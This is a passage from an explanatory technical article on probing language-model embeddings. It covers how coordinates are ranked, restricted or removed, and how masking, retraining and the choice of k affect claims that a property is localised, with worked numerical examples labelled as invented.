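# Testing whether a few embedding dimensions carry a property by keeping only the top-ranked ones

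## What the test asks and the terms it uses

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a piece of text, usually a word or a sentence. The list can have hundreds or thousands of entries, called coordinates. Researchers often report that a few coordinates carry some property of the text, such as the tense of its verb or the presence of a negation. As evidence, they usually rank the coordinates by importance for the property, train a simple classifier on the top few, and find that it does almost as well as one trained on all of them. People use this result to back at least four different claims, and whether it supports their conclusion depends on which claim they are making.

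Papers use different words for a single dimension. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for a single dimension of the output of any part of a network, and lists "feature", "unit" and "expert" as other authors' terms. "Coordinate" covers all of these. One layer of the base version of BERT, a language model used in much of this research, has 768 neurons. Papers also read the numbers from different places, though the test runs the same way on them. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) averages the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the pieces of a sentence. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses activations inside a single layer of larger models, read at the end of the prompt.

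A property is localised if a few particular coordinates carry it, and distributed if the information is spread over many. Redundancy, a separate concept, means that more than one set of coordinates carries the same information. For example, tense might be easy to read from three coordinates and equally easy from three others.

### A probe on five coordinates

Tense is a convenient example because a sentence can change tense and keep nearly everything else. One of Karwa and Singh's sentence pairs is "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly". Suppose a very small model gives each sentence an embedding with five coordinates. All the numbers in this example are invented.

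| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The river flows swiftly" | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "The river flowed swiftly" | −0.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probe's weight | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The weights belong to a probe, a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In this example the threshold is zero, and a total above it means "present". The first sentence gives 1.2 − 0.06 − 0.05 + 0.72 + 0 = 1.81, and the second gives −0.9 − 0.08 − 0.05 − 0.54 + 0 = −1.57, so the probe classifies both correctly.

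Training sets the weights using sentences already labeled for tense. The relevant accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out sentences, which are not used in training. The sentences used to choose coordinates must also be separate from those used for scoring, because a set chosen for doing well on certain sentences will look good on them again. For this reason, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) splits its data into three parts: one to fit the probe, one to choose the coordinates and one to score the result.

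An accuracy also has to be compared with chance accuracy, the score available with no information from the embedding, normally by always answering with the most common label. If half the test sentences are in the past tense, chance is 50%; if 130 out of 200 are, it is 65%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe for Latin scored slightly over 65% averaged over several grammatical attributes, but always giving the most common value would also have scored about 65%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a stricter baseline that several groups have used. They trained probes on vectors from a model with randomised weights and found that even those vectors held a good deal of decodable information.

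### Rank, restrict, measure, compare

The test itself has four steps.

1. Rank all the coordinates by estimated importance for the property, for instance by the size of the weight each one has in a trained probe.
2. Restrict the probe to the k highest-ranked coordinates, known as the top-k set.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on held-out data.
4. Compare that accuracy with the accuracy on all the coordinates, with chance, and with the accuracy on other sets of the same size.

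Ranking coordinates is a shortcut for finding the best set of k, because trying every set would take prohibitively long, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out. A vector of 768 coordinates contains 294,528 different pairs and about 2 × 10²² different sets of ten. Every practical ranking is therefore an approximation, and the ten top-ranked coordinates may well not be the best set of ten.

In the small example, ranking the coordinates by the size of their weights puts coordinate 1 first and coordinate 4 second. Suppose a researcher trains a new probe on each of several selections of coordinates and scores it on 200 held-out sentences, half in each tense.

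| Coordinates available to the probe | Accuracy | Retained accuracy | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 89% |
| 4 | 88% | 93% | 84% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 55% | 58% | 11% |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 89% | 94% | 87% |

Retained accuracy is the accuracy on the chosen coordinates divided by the accuracy on all of them, so coordinate 1 retains 90/95. Chance-corrected retention subtracts chance from both figures before dividing, which gives (90 − 50)/(95 − 50) for coordinate 1. The two measures can differ greatly. With coordinates 2, 3 and 5, the probe classifies 110 of the 200 sentences correctly, only ten more than expected by chance, but its retained accuracy is still 58%.

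In a restriction test, the researcher gives the probe only a chosen set of coordinates to see whether they are enough. In a removal test, the researcher takes the chosen set away and measures accuracy on the rest to see whether the probe can manage without it. The arithmetic is identical, and the two tests are easy to confuse. Here coordinate 1 alone is enough for 90% accuracy, but the probe barely needs it, since the other four coordinates reach 89% (bottom row of the table).

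Both tests come in two versions. Masking uses a probe already trained on all the coordinates and sets the unwanted coordinates to zero or to their mean. Retraining fits a new probe on the coordinates that remain. A masked probe's weights were fitted to the full set, so its accuracy can fall a long way even when the remaining coordinates contain plenty of information. The figures in the table are based on retraining.

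In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) established the basic method for this kind of study. They trained linear probes on the internal vectors of translation and language models, ranked individual coordinates by the probes' weights, and kept only the top or bottom 10, 15 or 20%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues later distinguished extrinsic probing, which tests whether a property can be predicted from an embedding, from intrinsic probing, which also examines whether the information is "focal" (concentrated in a few coordinates) or "dispersed" (spread over many).

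### Four claims from one accuracy figure

Imagine a paper which reports that ten coordinates out of 768 retain 95% of the full accuracy on tense. A reader could take this as evidence for any of the following:

1. These k coordinates suffice for a probe to predict the property.
2. They do better than other sets of k coordinates.
3. The remaining coordinates lack the information.
4. The model itself uses these coordinates.

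The list runs roughly from the most modest claim to the most ambitious, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a model could use ten coordinates whose information also exists elsewhere in the vector, or it could not use ten coordinates that hold the only copy of the information.

A restriction test is the right experiment for the claim that the coordinates suffice, as long as the accuracy comes from held-out data and is well above chance. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plot English verbs on just two coordinates of multilingual BERT, and the present and past tenses largely separate. This is good evidence for the limited claim that tense is mostly readable from two numbers. However, a probe can also score well by memorising which label goes with which word. Belinkov's review covers a check for this called selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real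 labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels that stay fixed for each word type.

To show that the chosen coordinates are better than others, researchers must run the same restriction test on the others. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested each of their rankings in forward and reverse order, and added a random ordering for comparison. The comparison can change the conclusion. When Vankadaru and colleagues looked for signs of false answers in models answering medical questions, their selected coordinates beat random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) reports that the advantage shrank in a similar way in its search for signs of factual error. In the five-coordinate example, coordinate 1 beats coordinate 4 by four sentences out of 200, a gap that sampling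 noise could easily produce.

The restriction test can't check the third claim, that the remaining coordinates lack the information, because it never uses those coordinates. Checking it requires a removal test, in which the researcher removes the top-k set and retrains the probe on the remaining coordinates. If the claim is true, accuracy should drop to about chance. In the example it drops only from 95% to 89%, so the claim is false, even though coordinate 1 performed well on its own.

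There is reason to expect this outcome in real models too. Sajjad and colleagues trace much of the redundancy in language models to training choices such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to spread information across its parts. They cite a study of GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, that found coordinates specialised for word frequency in a version trained without dropout, but a more redundant encoding of that information in the version trained with it.

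Even if a probe's accuracy drops to chance in a removal test, the remaining coordinates may still carry the property in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Suppose a sentence is in the present tense whenever two coordinates have the same sign and in the past tense whenever their signs differ. The two coordinates together determine the tense completely. Yet if the four combinations of signs are equally common and the values equally large, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, does worse, because it learns weights of zero and gives every sentence even odds of either tense.

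A probe's accuracy cannot establish that the model uses the coordinates. As Belinkov explains, the researcher trains the probe separately from the model, so its accuracy shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not whether the model's predictions depend on it. Researchers test that with an intervention, changing the coordinates inside the running model and observing the output.

A change in the output isn't sufficient by itself either. Antverg and Belinkov wanted an intervention on tense to turn "sleeps" into "slept", changing only the tense of the verb. If a different verb comes out, the coordinates matter to the model, but the result is poor evidence that they matter for tense specifically. Their results also give a reason to distinguish what a probe can detect from what the model uses. The method that generally had the highest accuracy in their probing experiments did worse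 than the other two methods in most of their interventions on multilingual BERT.

### Which claim each use depends on

People usually want to know where a property sits for a practical purpose, and some purposes require more than others. Compression requires the least, because the coordinates that are kept only need to be sufficient for the task. If a classifier works almost as well on a tenth of the coordinates, an engineer can discard the rest, even if some other tenth would have worked too. Sajjad and colleagues describe a procedure that cut the inputs for several tasks to under 10% of the coordinates while keeping more than 97% of the performance, and that ran up to 6.2 times faster on tasks that label each word in a sentence.

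Removing a sensitive attribute is much more demanding. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that finding the coordinates responsible for gender or race could help reduce bias. Someone who deletes a few "gender coordinates" from an embedding and passes the rest to another system needs the remaining coordinates to contain no usable information about gender. A good score in a restriction test is no evidence that they meet this requirement.

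Editing coordinates can change a model's behaviour only if the model uses them. Sajjad and colleagues recount how Bau and others found coordinates in a translation model that were positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, then changed their values to turn translations from the present into the past. Because that experiment intervened on the model from the start, its conclusion did not depend on a probe. Vankadaru and colleagues' probes reliably detected hallucination, the production of false answers, but adjusting the coordinates most associated with it did not reliably control it.

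*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that claims about small sets of neurons have important implications for auditing models, but researchers rarely test those claims against the known failure modes of the probing methods behind them. An auditor who only wants to flag likely errors needs coordinates that are sufficient for a probe, including on new data. To claim that those coordinates also cause the errors, the auditor needs an intervention.

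## How coordinates are ranked

Ideally, a researcher would skip ranking and search directly for the best set of k coordinates. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues write that search as an optimisation problem. For every set C of the allowed size, fit a probe on those coordinates alone, then choose the set with the highest value of

Σ log p(correct label | coordinates in C)

The sum runs over held-out examples, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a manageable time as the vectors get longer. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, count 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets of a BERT vector's coordinates, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

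*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which rules out many sets of coordinates at once, to find a k-coordinate probe and prove that no better one exists. This works only for small k. The paper first shortlists coordinates with a quick ranking, so the proof covers only the shortlist.

The other studies all rank the coordinates. This limits which sets they can select, because the top two coordinates in a ranking always include the top one, while the best pair may leave out the best single coordinate. This happens in a worked example below.

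### Weights of a trained probe

In the weight ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, the coordinates with the largest absolute weights come first. Training the probe minimises

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the weights. The first term measures prediction error. The other two, called the L1 and L2 penalties, grow with the size of the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their strength. Using both together is called elastic-net regularisation.

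If the property has many labels, such as parts of speech, each label has its own weights. For each label, Dalvi and colleagues select the coordinates with the largest absolute weights that together make up a small percentage of the label's total absolute weight. They put these coordinates at the top of the list, then raise the percentage in steps to 100%, adding any new coordinates to the end of the list at each step.

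The two penalties treat correlated coordinates differently. Suppose two coordinates always have equal values and the probe's weights on them must sum to 6. Weights of 6 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 3 and 3. The L1 penalty is 6λ₁ in both cases, but the L2 penalty is 36λ₂ for the uneven split and 18λ₂ for the even one, so L2 spreads the weight. In real data, the two coordinates' values are never exactly equal, and L1 tends to keep whichever coordinate fits the training sample slightly better and set the other's weight to zero. A different sample can reverse which one it keeps.

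Spreading the weight across copies causes a different problem. If ten copies share a weight of 6, each gets 0.6 and ranks below an unrelated coordinate with a weight of 1. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes L1 as suited to finding a few specialised neurons and L2 as suited to finding groups that encode a concept jointly. Elastic net combines the two penalties, but the researcher has to choose their relative strengths.

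That choice affects accuracy as well as order. On English part-of-speech tagging, Dalvi and colleagues' probe scored 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with both set to 0.00001, the value they adopted. With the L1 penalty alone at 0.001 it scored 82.8%, and at 0.01 only 47.7%. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, automate the choice by trying seven values for each penalty, 49 pairs in all, and scoring each pair by

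0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_penalised)

A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies using only the top and bottom 20% of coordinates. A_free and A_penalised are the accuracies using all coordinates, without and with the penalties respectively. The search favours penalties that widen the gap between A_top and A_bottom, so that gap is evidence only when measured on data the search did not use.

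Weights also depend on units. A linear probe uses only the product of weight and value, so if a coordinate's values were ten times larger, a weight one tenth the size would give the same predictions. The coordinate would then rank lower despite carrying the same information. Penalties on large weights complicate this because they fall most heavily on coordinates with small values, which need large weights. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before training removes the dependence on units, but weights still depend on correlations between coordinates. For these reasons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that selecting coordinates by performance would be more robust than selecting them by weight.

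The great advantage of weights is cost. Once the researcher has settled the penalties, a single fit ranks all the coordinates, for every label.

### Difference of class means

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a ranking that needs no probe at all, which they call Probeless. For each label z, average the vectors of all words with that label to get a mean vector q(z). Then score every coordinate by

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

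with the sum running over pairs of labels, and sort. For a property with two labels, r is just the gap between two averages. Grammatical case has up to 32 values in the annotation scheme that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used, which makes 496 pairs. The computation is still only averaging and sorting.

Two coordinates can have the same sum but distinguish different labels. Suppose one coordinate averages 0 for first-person verbs, 0 for second-person and 3 for third-person. Its score is 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. A coordinate with averages of 0, 1.5 and 3 also scores 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 6, but it separates the first person from the second on average, which the other doesn't. The sum also gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

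Fan and colleagues rank coordinates for a single concept by their mean over words that have the concept minus their mean over all other words. They don't take the absolute value of this difference, so a coordinate that drops sharply when the concept is present would end up at the bottom of the list. Taking the absolute value would rank coordinates by how strongly they respond in either direction.

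The method has become a standard first step for very long vectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used it on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer vector, mostly zeros, whose entries researchers hope to interpret one by one. Their vectors had up to about a million entries. They kept the 16 or 128 entries with the largest absolute difference between the two class means in the training data, then trained an L1-penalized logistic regression on those entries.

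Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the same ranking to the same 113 tasks, keeping 1 to 32 coordinates. They compared a model's own neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate one layer of a model using only a few active features at a time. They measured probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With a single coordinate, probes on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.856 using neurons and 0.845 using transcoder features, and neurons scored higher on all eight models in that comparison.

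A large difference in means can come from something that merely accompanies the property in the training data. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection of the phrase "living room", the top eight entries by mean difference included one with an automatically generated description about mentions of living rooms and another with a description about materials for scientific experiments. The researchers asked a language model to reorder the eight by relevance. On test sentences in a different language, the entry it ranked first scored 0.024 higher in AUC on its own than all eight together.

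The formula also leaves out how much values vary within each class, so a noisy coordinate on a large scale can rank above a precise one on a small scale. Because it scores each coordinate separately, ten copies of a good coordinate take ten of the top places.

### Four coordinates, several orders

An invented example shows how much ranking coordinates by weight can differ from ranking them by mean difference. Half the sentences are in the present tense and half in the past. Within each tense, the four coordinates are normally distributed with the same spread. Coordinates 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with sentence length, and all other pairs are uncorrelated.

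| Coordinate | Difference of means | Standard deviation within a tense | Probe weight | Weight after standardising | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 89% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −4.44 | −4.44 | 50% |

The probe weights are the ones an unpenalised logistic regression would approach with unlimited data. For normal distributions like these, they equal the inverse covariance matrix times the vector of differences in means. The weight of an uncorrelated coordinate is its difference in means divided by its squared standard deviation, so coordinate 2 gets 1/0.16 = 6.25.

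Ranking the coordinates by mean difference gives the order 1, 3, 2, 4, and ranking them by probe weight gives 2, 3, 4, 1. Coordinate 1 drops from first to last because its gap between tenses, though wide, is smaller than the spread of its values. After standardising, ranking by probe weight gives 3, 4, 2, 1.

Coordinate 4 contains no information about tense. The probe gives it weight because it shares much of coordinate 3's noise, and the probe can use it to subtract that noise. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Labelling coordinate 4 a "tense coordinate" because of its weight would be wrong, but dropping it would reduce accuracy. Coordinates 3 and 4 together give 95.2%, the best result of any pair. The top two by unstandardised weight (2 and 3) give 94.5%, and the top two by mean difference (1 and 3) give 86.8%.

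Coordinate 2 is the best single coordinate but isn't in the best pair, so no ranking of these four coordinates can select the best set for both k = 1 and k = 2.

### Mutual information and the signed-rank test

Two other statistics also score coordinates one at a time. Mutual information measures how much knowing a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

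The formula needs a limited number of values, so Karwa and Singh sort each coordinate's values into 10 bins holding equal numbers of sentences, then count how often each label occurs in each bin. Because the bins depend only on the order of the values, rescaling a coordinate has no effect.

Mutual information can detect patterns that a difference of means misses. Suppose a coordinate's values are divided into four bins with equal numbers of sentences, and the present-tense sentences fill the two middle bins while the past-tense ones fill the two outer bins. The means can be identical, but the bin determines the tense, so the mutual information is one full bit. A linear probe can only put one threshold on this coordinate, so it classifies at most 75% of the sentences correctly. Ranking by mutual information can therefore place coordinates at the top that a linear probe can't fully use. The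 number of bins also matters, because wide bins blur real differences, while narrow bins with few sentences in each produce apparent information by chance.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits data in matched pairs, such as Karwa and Singh's sentences that differ only in tense. For each coordinate, the test subtracts the second sentence's value from the first's in every pair, drops any zeros, ranks the remaining differences from smallest to largest absolute value, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With differences of 2.1, 0.4, −0.1, 1.0 and 0.7, the positive ones have ranks 5, 2, 4 and 3, which total 14 out of a possible 15. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, the total would average 7.5. The test converts the total into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance, and coordinates with smaller p-values rank higher.

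The test measures how consistent a difference is across pairs, not how large it is. Suppose a coordinate is exactly 0.1 higher in the present-tense sentence of each of 1,000 pairs, and its values have a standard deviation of 1 across sentences. Every difference is positive, so the p-value is almost zero. Pairing cancels the variation between sentences, but a probe receives one sentence at a time, so that variation remains. If the values follow a normal distribution, the best threshold on this coordinate classifies only about 52% of sentences correctly.

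None of these statistics can detect information that exists only in a combination of coordinates. Take a noisier version of the earlier example, in which matching signs meant the present tense. Two coordinates each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both tenses, but their correlation is 0.9 in present-tense sentences and −0.9 in past-tense ones. Because each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both tenses, the difference of means and the mutual information are both zero, and the signed-rank test has no difference to detect. Yet guessing "present" whenever the two values have the same sign is right about 86% of the time.

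Karwa and Singh combine the signed-rank test, mutual information and a weight-based method into a composite score for each coordinate. Adding more statistics computed on one coordinate at a time to such a score would not recover a pair like this.

### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Greedy selection ranks coordinates by how well they work together. It tries every coordinate alone and keeps the best, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining coordinate works best with those already kept. An ordinary probe needs a new fit for every trial, so selecting 50 coordinates out of 768 takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 fits. Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the total for 51 selections.

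Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the refitting with what they call a decomposable probe. They model the vectors for each label v as a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, and get the probability of a label from Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) ∝ p(v) × N(h | μ_v, Σ_v)

Here h is the vector and p(v) is the label's overall frequency. Any subset of a Gaussian's coordinates also follows a Gaussian distribution, with the matching entries of the mean and covariance. For example, the probe for coordinates 5 and 90 uses entries 5 and 90 of μ_v and the two-by-two block of Σ_v from rows and columns 5 and 90. One fit on all 768 coordinates therefore gives a probe for every subset. A linear probe would have to be retrained for each subset, because the weight of each coordinate depends on which others were present in training.

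At each step, the selection then adds the coordinate that most improves the log-probability of the correct labels on held-out data. A near-copy of a coordinate already in the set adds little, so it is not selected. Each label has its own covariance matrix, so the probe can also use curved boundaries and differences in correlation, and it would match the same-sign rule's accuracy on the 86% pair above.

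The ranking depends on many estimates, since a covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries for each label. With fewer examples than coordinates, the usual estimate fails, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stabilise it with a Bayesian prior. The Gaussian assumption is another weakness because, as Antverg and Belinkov point out, a coordinate can be informative without following a Gaussian distribution. The probe models such a coordinate badly, so adding it doesn't improve performance and the selection leaves it out.

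Greedy selection can also miss the best set of coordinates. If a vector contains the 86% pair and a third, unrelated coordinate that reaches 60% alone, greedy selection takes the third coordinate first, since each member of the pair scores 50% alone. Adding one member of the pair then gains nothing, so with k = 2 the method finishes at 60% and misses the pair. The search covers every set of size one, but its coverage shrinks quickly as sets get larger. To choose ten coordinates out of 768, it examines only 7,635 sets, a tiny fraction of those possible.

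### One probe trained for many subsets

Stańczak and colleagues keep the greedy search but drop the Gaussian assumption. Their latent-variable probe, linear in most of their experiments, treats the set of available coordinates C as an unknown and averages over all the possibilities:

p(π | h) = Σ p(π | C, h) p(C)

where π is the label and the sum runs over every subset. That sum is far too long to compute, so they draw a few random subsets at each training step (five in their experiments) from a distribution q, set the other coordinates to zero, and adjust the probe. Formally, they maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the labels,

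E_q[log p(π, C | h)] + H(q)

where E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q and H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when q spreads its probability over many subsets. The result is a single set of weights that works tolerably well whichever coordinates are missing.

They tested two ways to draw subsets. Poisson sampling includes each coordinate independently with probability w/(1 + w), where w is a number learned for that coordinate. Conditional Poisson sampling first picks a size at random, then a random subset of that size. Dalvi and colleagues' linear probe is the special case in which every draw contains all the coordinates. This is one reason its weights can work poorly after masking.

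On 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, both versions generally recovered more information from the chosen coordinates than the Gaussian or the ordinary linear probe. In one comparison, on English grammatical number, training took minutes at most, while refitting a probe for each set took several hours. Because the weights are shared across subsets, a new probe fitted to a particular subset can still do better. The search is still greedy, so it can miss the same kinds of sets.

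### Recursive feature elimination

Recursive feature elimination starts with a probe trained on all the coordinates. It discards the coordinate with the smallest absolute weight, retrains the probe on the rest, and repeats until k remain. Karwa and Singh stop at 20, which takes 748 rounds when starting from 768 and removing one at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use a faster, related method called adaptive thresholding, which cuts the set down in steps and retrains after each one.

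Retraining fixes much of the weight-sharing problem. When one of ten copies is removed, retraining spreads its weight over the other nine, so the remaining copies move up the ranking as the group shrinks. The ranking still depends on the coordinates' units, so standardising is still necessary. Early mistakes also remain a risk, because a discarded coordinate never comes back and the first rounds use weights fitted with every coordinate present, when the estimates are noisiest.

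In the four-coordinate example with standardised values, elimination drops coordinate 1 and then coordinate 2, which leaves the best pair, 3 and 4. Another round drops coordinate 4 and leaves coordinate 3, although the best single coordinate is 2. Greedy selection by accuracy starts with coordinate 2 but then adds 3, so it misses the best pair.

### Choosing a method for a given k

Greedy selection appears to work best for small k. Antverg and Belinkov compared rankings on multilingual BERT and found that, on small sets of coordinates, even the linear probe did better with the greedy Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights. On larger sets, the linear ranking did better. Ranking by mean difference usually did worse than both, though the best ranking also depends on the probe.

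This pattern makes sense because greedy selection tests each coordinate together with the few already chosen, which is how a small restricted probe will use it. Weights from a full probe describe each coordinate's contribution when all the others are present, so they are a better guide when k is in the hundreds than when it is five. If k is very small and a shortlist is acceptable, Gurnee and colleagues' exact search avoids the errors of greedy selection. For vectors with a million entries, a mean-difference shortlist may be the only computationally feasible first step.

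When coordinates are correlated, the right ranking method depends on how the selected coordinates will be used. Greedy selection and L1 weights tend to keep one coordinate from each correlated group, which suits compression. Deleting a property requires finding the other copies as well. Mean difference, calculated on standardised coordinates, is safer for deletion because close copies get similar scores and appear near each other in the list, however many there are.

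## Keeping only the top-ranked coordinates

After ranking the coordinates, the researcher keeps the top k, removes the rest and measures a probe's accuracy on what is left. Accuracy can differ greatly depending on whether the probe is retrained. Dalvi and colleagues kept the top 10% of a translation model's coordinates for English part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 69.8% when they masked the other coordinates, but reached 89.1% when they retrained the probe on the same 10%.

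### Masking and the old weights

For a property with two labels, a linear probe computes the score

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the coordinates, w₁ to w_d are their weights, and b is a constant that training also fits. Masking a coordinate with zero removes only its w × x term from the sum. A coordinate with a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to the score, so masking it barely changes the score, however much information the coordinate contains.

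Suppose a probe has a weight of 1 on ten of 768 coordinates and 0.05 on the other 758, and the coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Masking the 758 typically moves the probe's score by 0.05 × √758, or about 1.4, while masking the ten moves it by √10, or about 3.2. Testing a ranking by weight on the same probe that produced it therefore favors the ranking. Keeping the top coordinates preserves most of the score because the ranking selects the ones with the largest effect on it.

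The test isn't entirely circular, because it uses held-out text, where a large weight fitted to noise in training wouldn't help. But it can give badly wrong results when coordinates are redundant. Suppose two coordinates are exact copies, and the L1 penalty has left one with a weight of 6 and the other with a weight of 0. If the researcher masks everything except the zero-weight copy, every sentence gets the same score and accuracy drops to chance. Yet a new probe trained on that copy would do exactly as well as one trained on the other.

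Masking also puts rankings from sources other than the probe at a disadvantage. If a researcher ranks coordinates by difference of means and then masks a linear probe, the result depends partly on how closely the ranking matches the probe's weights.

### Zero or the mean

The value that replaces a masked coordinate also affects accuracy. Suppose a probe's scores average 1 for present-tense sentences and −1 for past-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group. With the threshold at zero and equal numbers of each tense, the probe classifies 89% of sentences correctly. Suppose also that one coordinate is 5 in every sentence and has a weight of 0.3. It adds 1.5 to every score, and training has set b to cancel this out. The coordinate contains no information about tense, but setting it to zero lowers every score by 1.5. Most present-tense sentences then fall below the threshold,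 and accuracy drops to 63%.

Replacing the coordinate with its mean over the training data leaves accuracy at 89%, because this removes only the variation between sentences and keeps the coordinate's constant contribution. If the researcher has standardised the coordinates by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the mean is zero, so replacing a coordinate with its mean is the same as setting it to zero.

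Choosing a replacement value is harder when researchers mask parts of the running model, because later layers process that value in complicated ways. Much of the evidence comes from work on circuits, small sets of model components that researchers believe perform a task. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zero, but in only 3% when they came from a different input. Zero did better because it also removed components outside the circuit that had been suppressing the prediction.

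Replacing removed values with zero sometimes hurts performance more than replacing them with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that more components had to stay in the model to maintain performance with zero than with the mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that both replacements can create combinations of values that never occurred in training, and the model's behaviour on them may not reflect how it normally works. A sensible precaution is to repeat the experiment with another replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does.

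### What retraining measures

Masking measures how much one particular probe relies on the coordinates, while retraining measures how well any probe of that type can predict the property from them. Retraining is therefore the right test of the claim that k coordinates suffice.

In the four-coordinate example from the discussion of rankings, the full probe gave coordinate 3 a weight of 5.56 because coordinate 4 canceled some of its noise. If the researcher keeps only coordinates 2 and 3, that weight is too large, and the best value is 2. Masking with the mean gives 92.3% accuracy and retraining gives 94.5%, a difference that comes entirely from the outdated weights.

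Retraining takes more work, since the best penalty for 768 coordinates may be wrong for ten. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* first selects the coordinates, then tries 11 penalty strengths, chooses between them on a fifth of the training data, and refits the probe on all of it. A researcher who tunes the full probe carefully but leaves the small one on default settings will underestimate how much accuracy the small one retains.

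Papers can be hard to classify because "zeroing out" describes both methods. It means masking if the researcher zeroes the coordinates after training the probe, and retraining if they zero them before training a new one. In the 2022 paper by Durrani and colleagues, the description of the penalty search refers to masking a trained classifier, but the pseudocode trains new probes on the zeroed vectors.

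Retraining removes the advantage that masking gives a weight-based ranking. But a good result still doesn't show that the ranking was good, because a poorly ranked set can also do well when coordinates are redundant.

### Choosing k

Fixing k in advance is the simplest option and makes results easy to compare between models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 1, 20 and 100 features. When tuning the probe, it repeats the feature selection inside each training fold, so the examples used to evaluate a setting don't influence which features are selected.

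A fixed percentage is harder to interpret because the number of coordinates it keeps depends on the length of the vector. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) joined the vectors from all 13 layers of BERT, counting the embedding layer, into one vector of 9,984 coordinates. Keeping 4% of these leaves about 400, which is more than half of the 768 coordinates in a single layer.

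Sometimes the selection rule determines k. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) kept the coordinates that its sparse probes selected in at least 12 of 15 repetitions. This left 45 to 62 of the 9,216 coordinates, depending on which model had generated the text. Probes using only those coordinates scored between 86.5% and 97.2%, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the paper's main evaluation probe.

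Another common approach is to look for the smallest k that reaches a target. Durrani and colleagues train a probe on all the coordinates, then retrain on a growing top-k set, adding about 1% of the coordinates at a time. They stop once accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the full probe's. The resulting k sounds like a fact about the model, but it depends heavily on the tolerance. Here are two invented properties, both with 50% chance accuracy:

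| k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property A | 58% | 70% | 79% | 87% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Property B | 90% | 92% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

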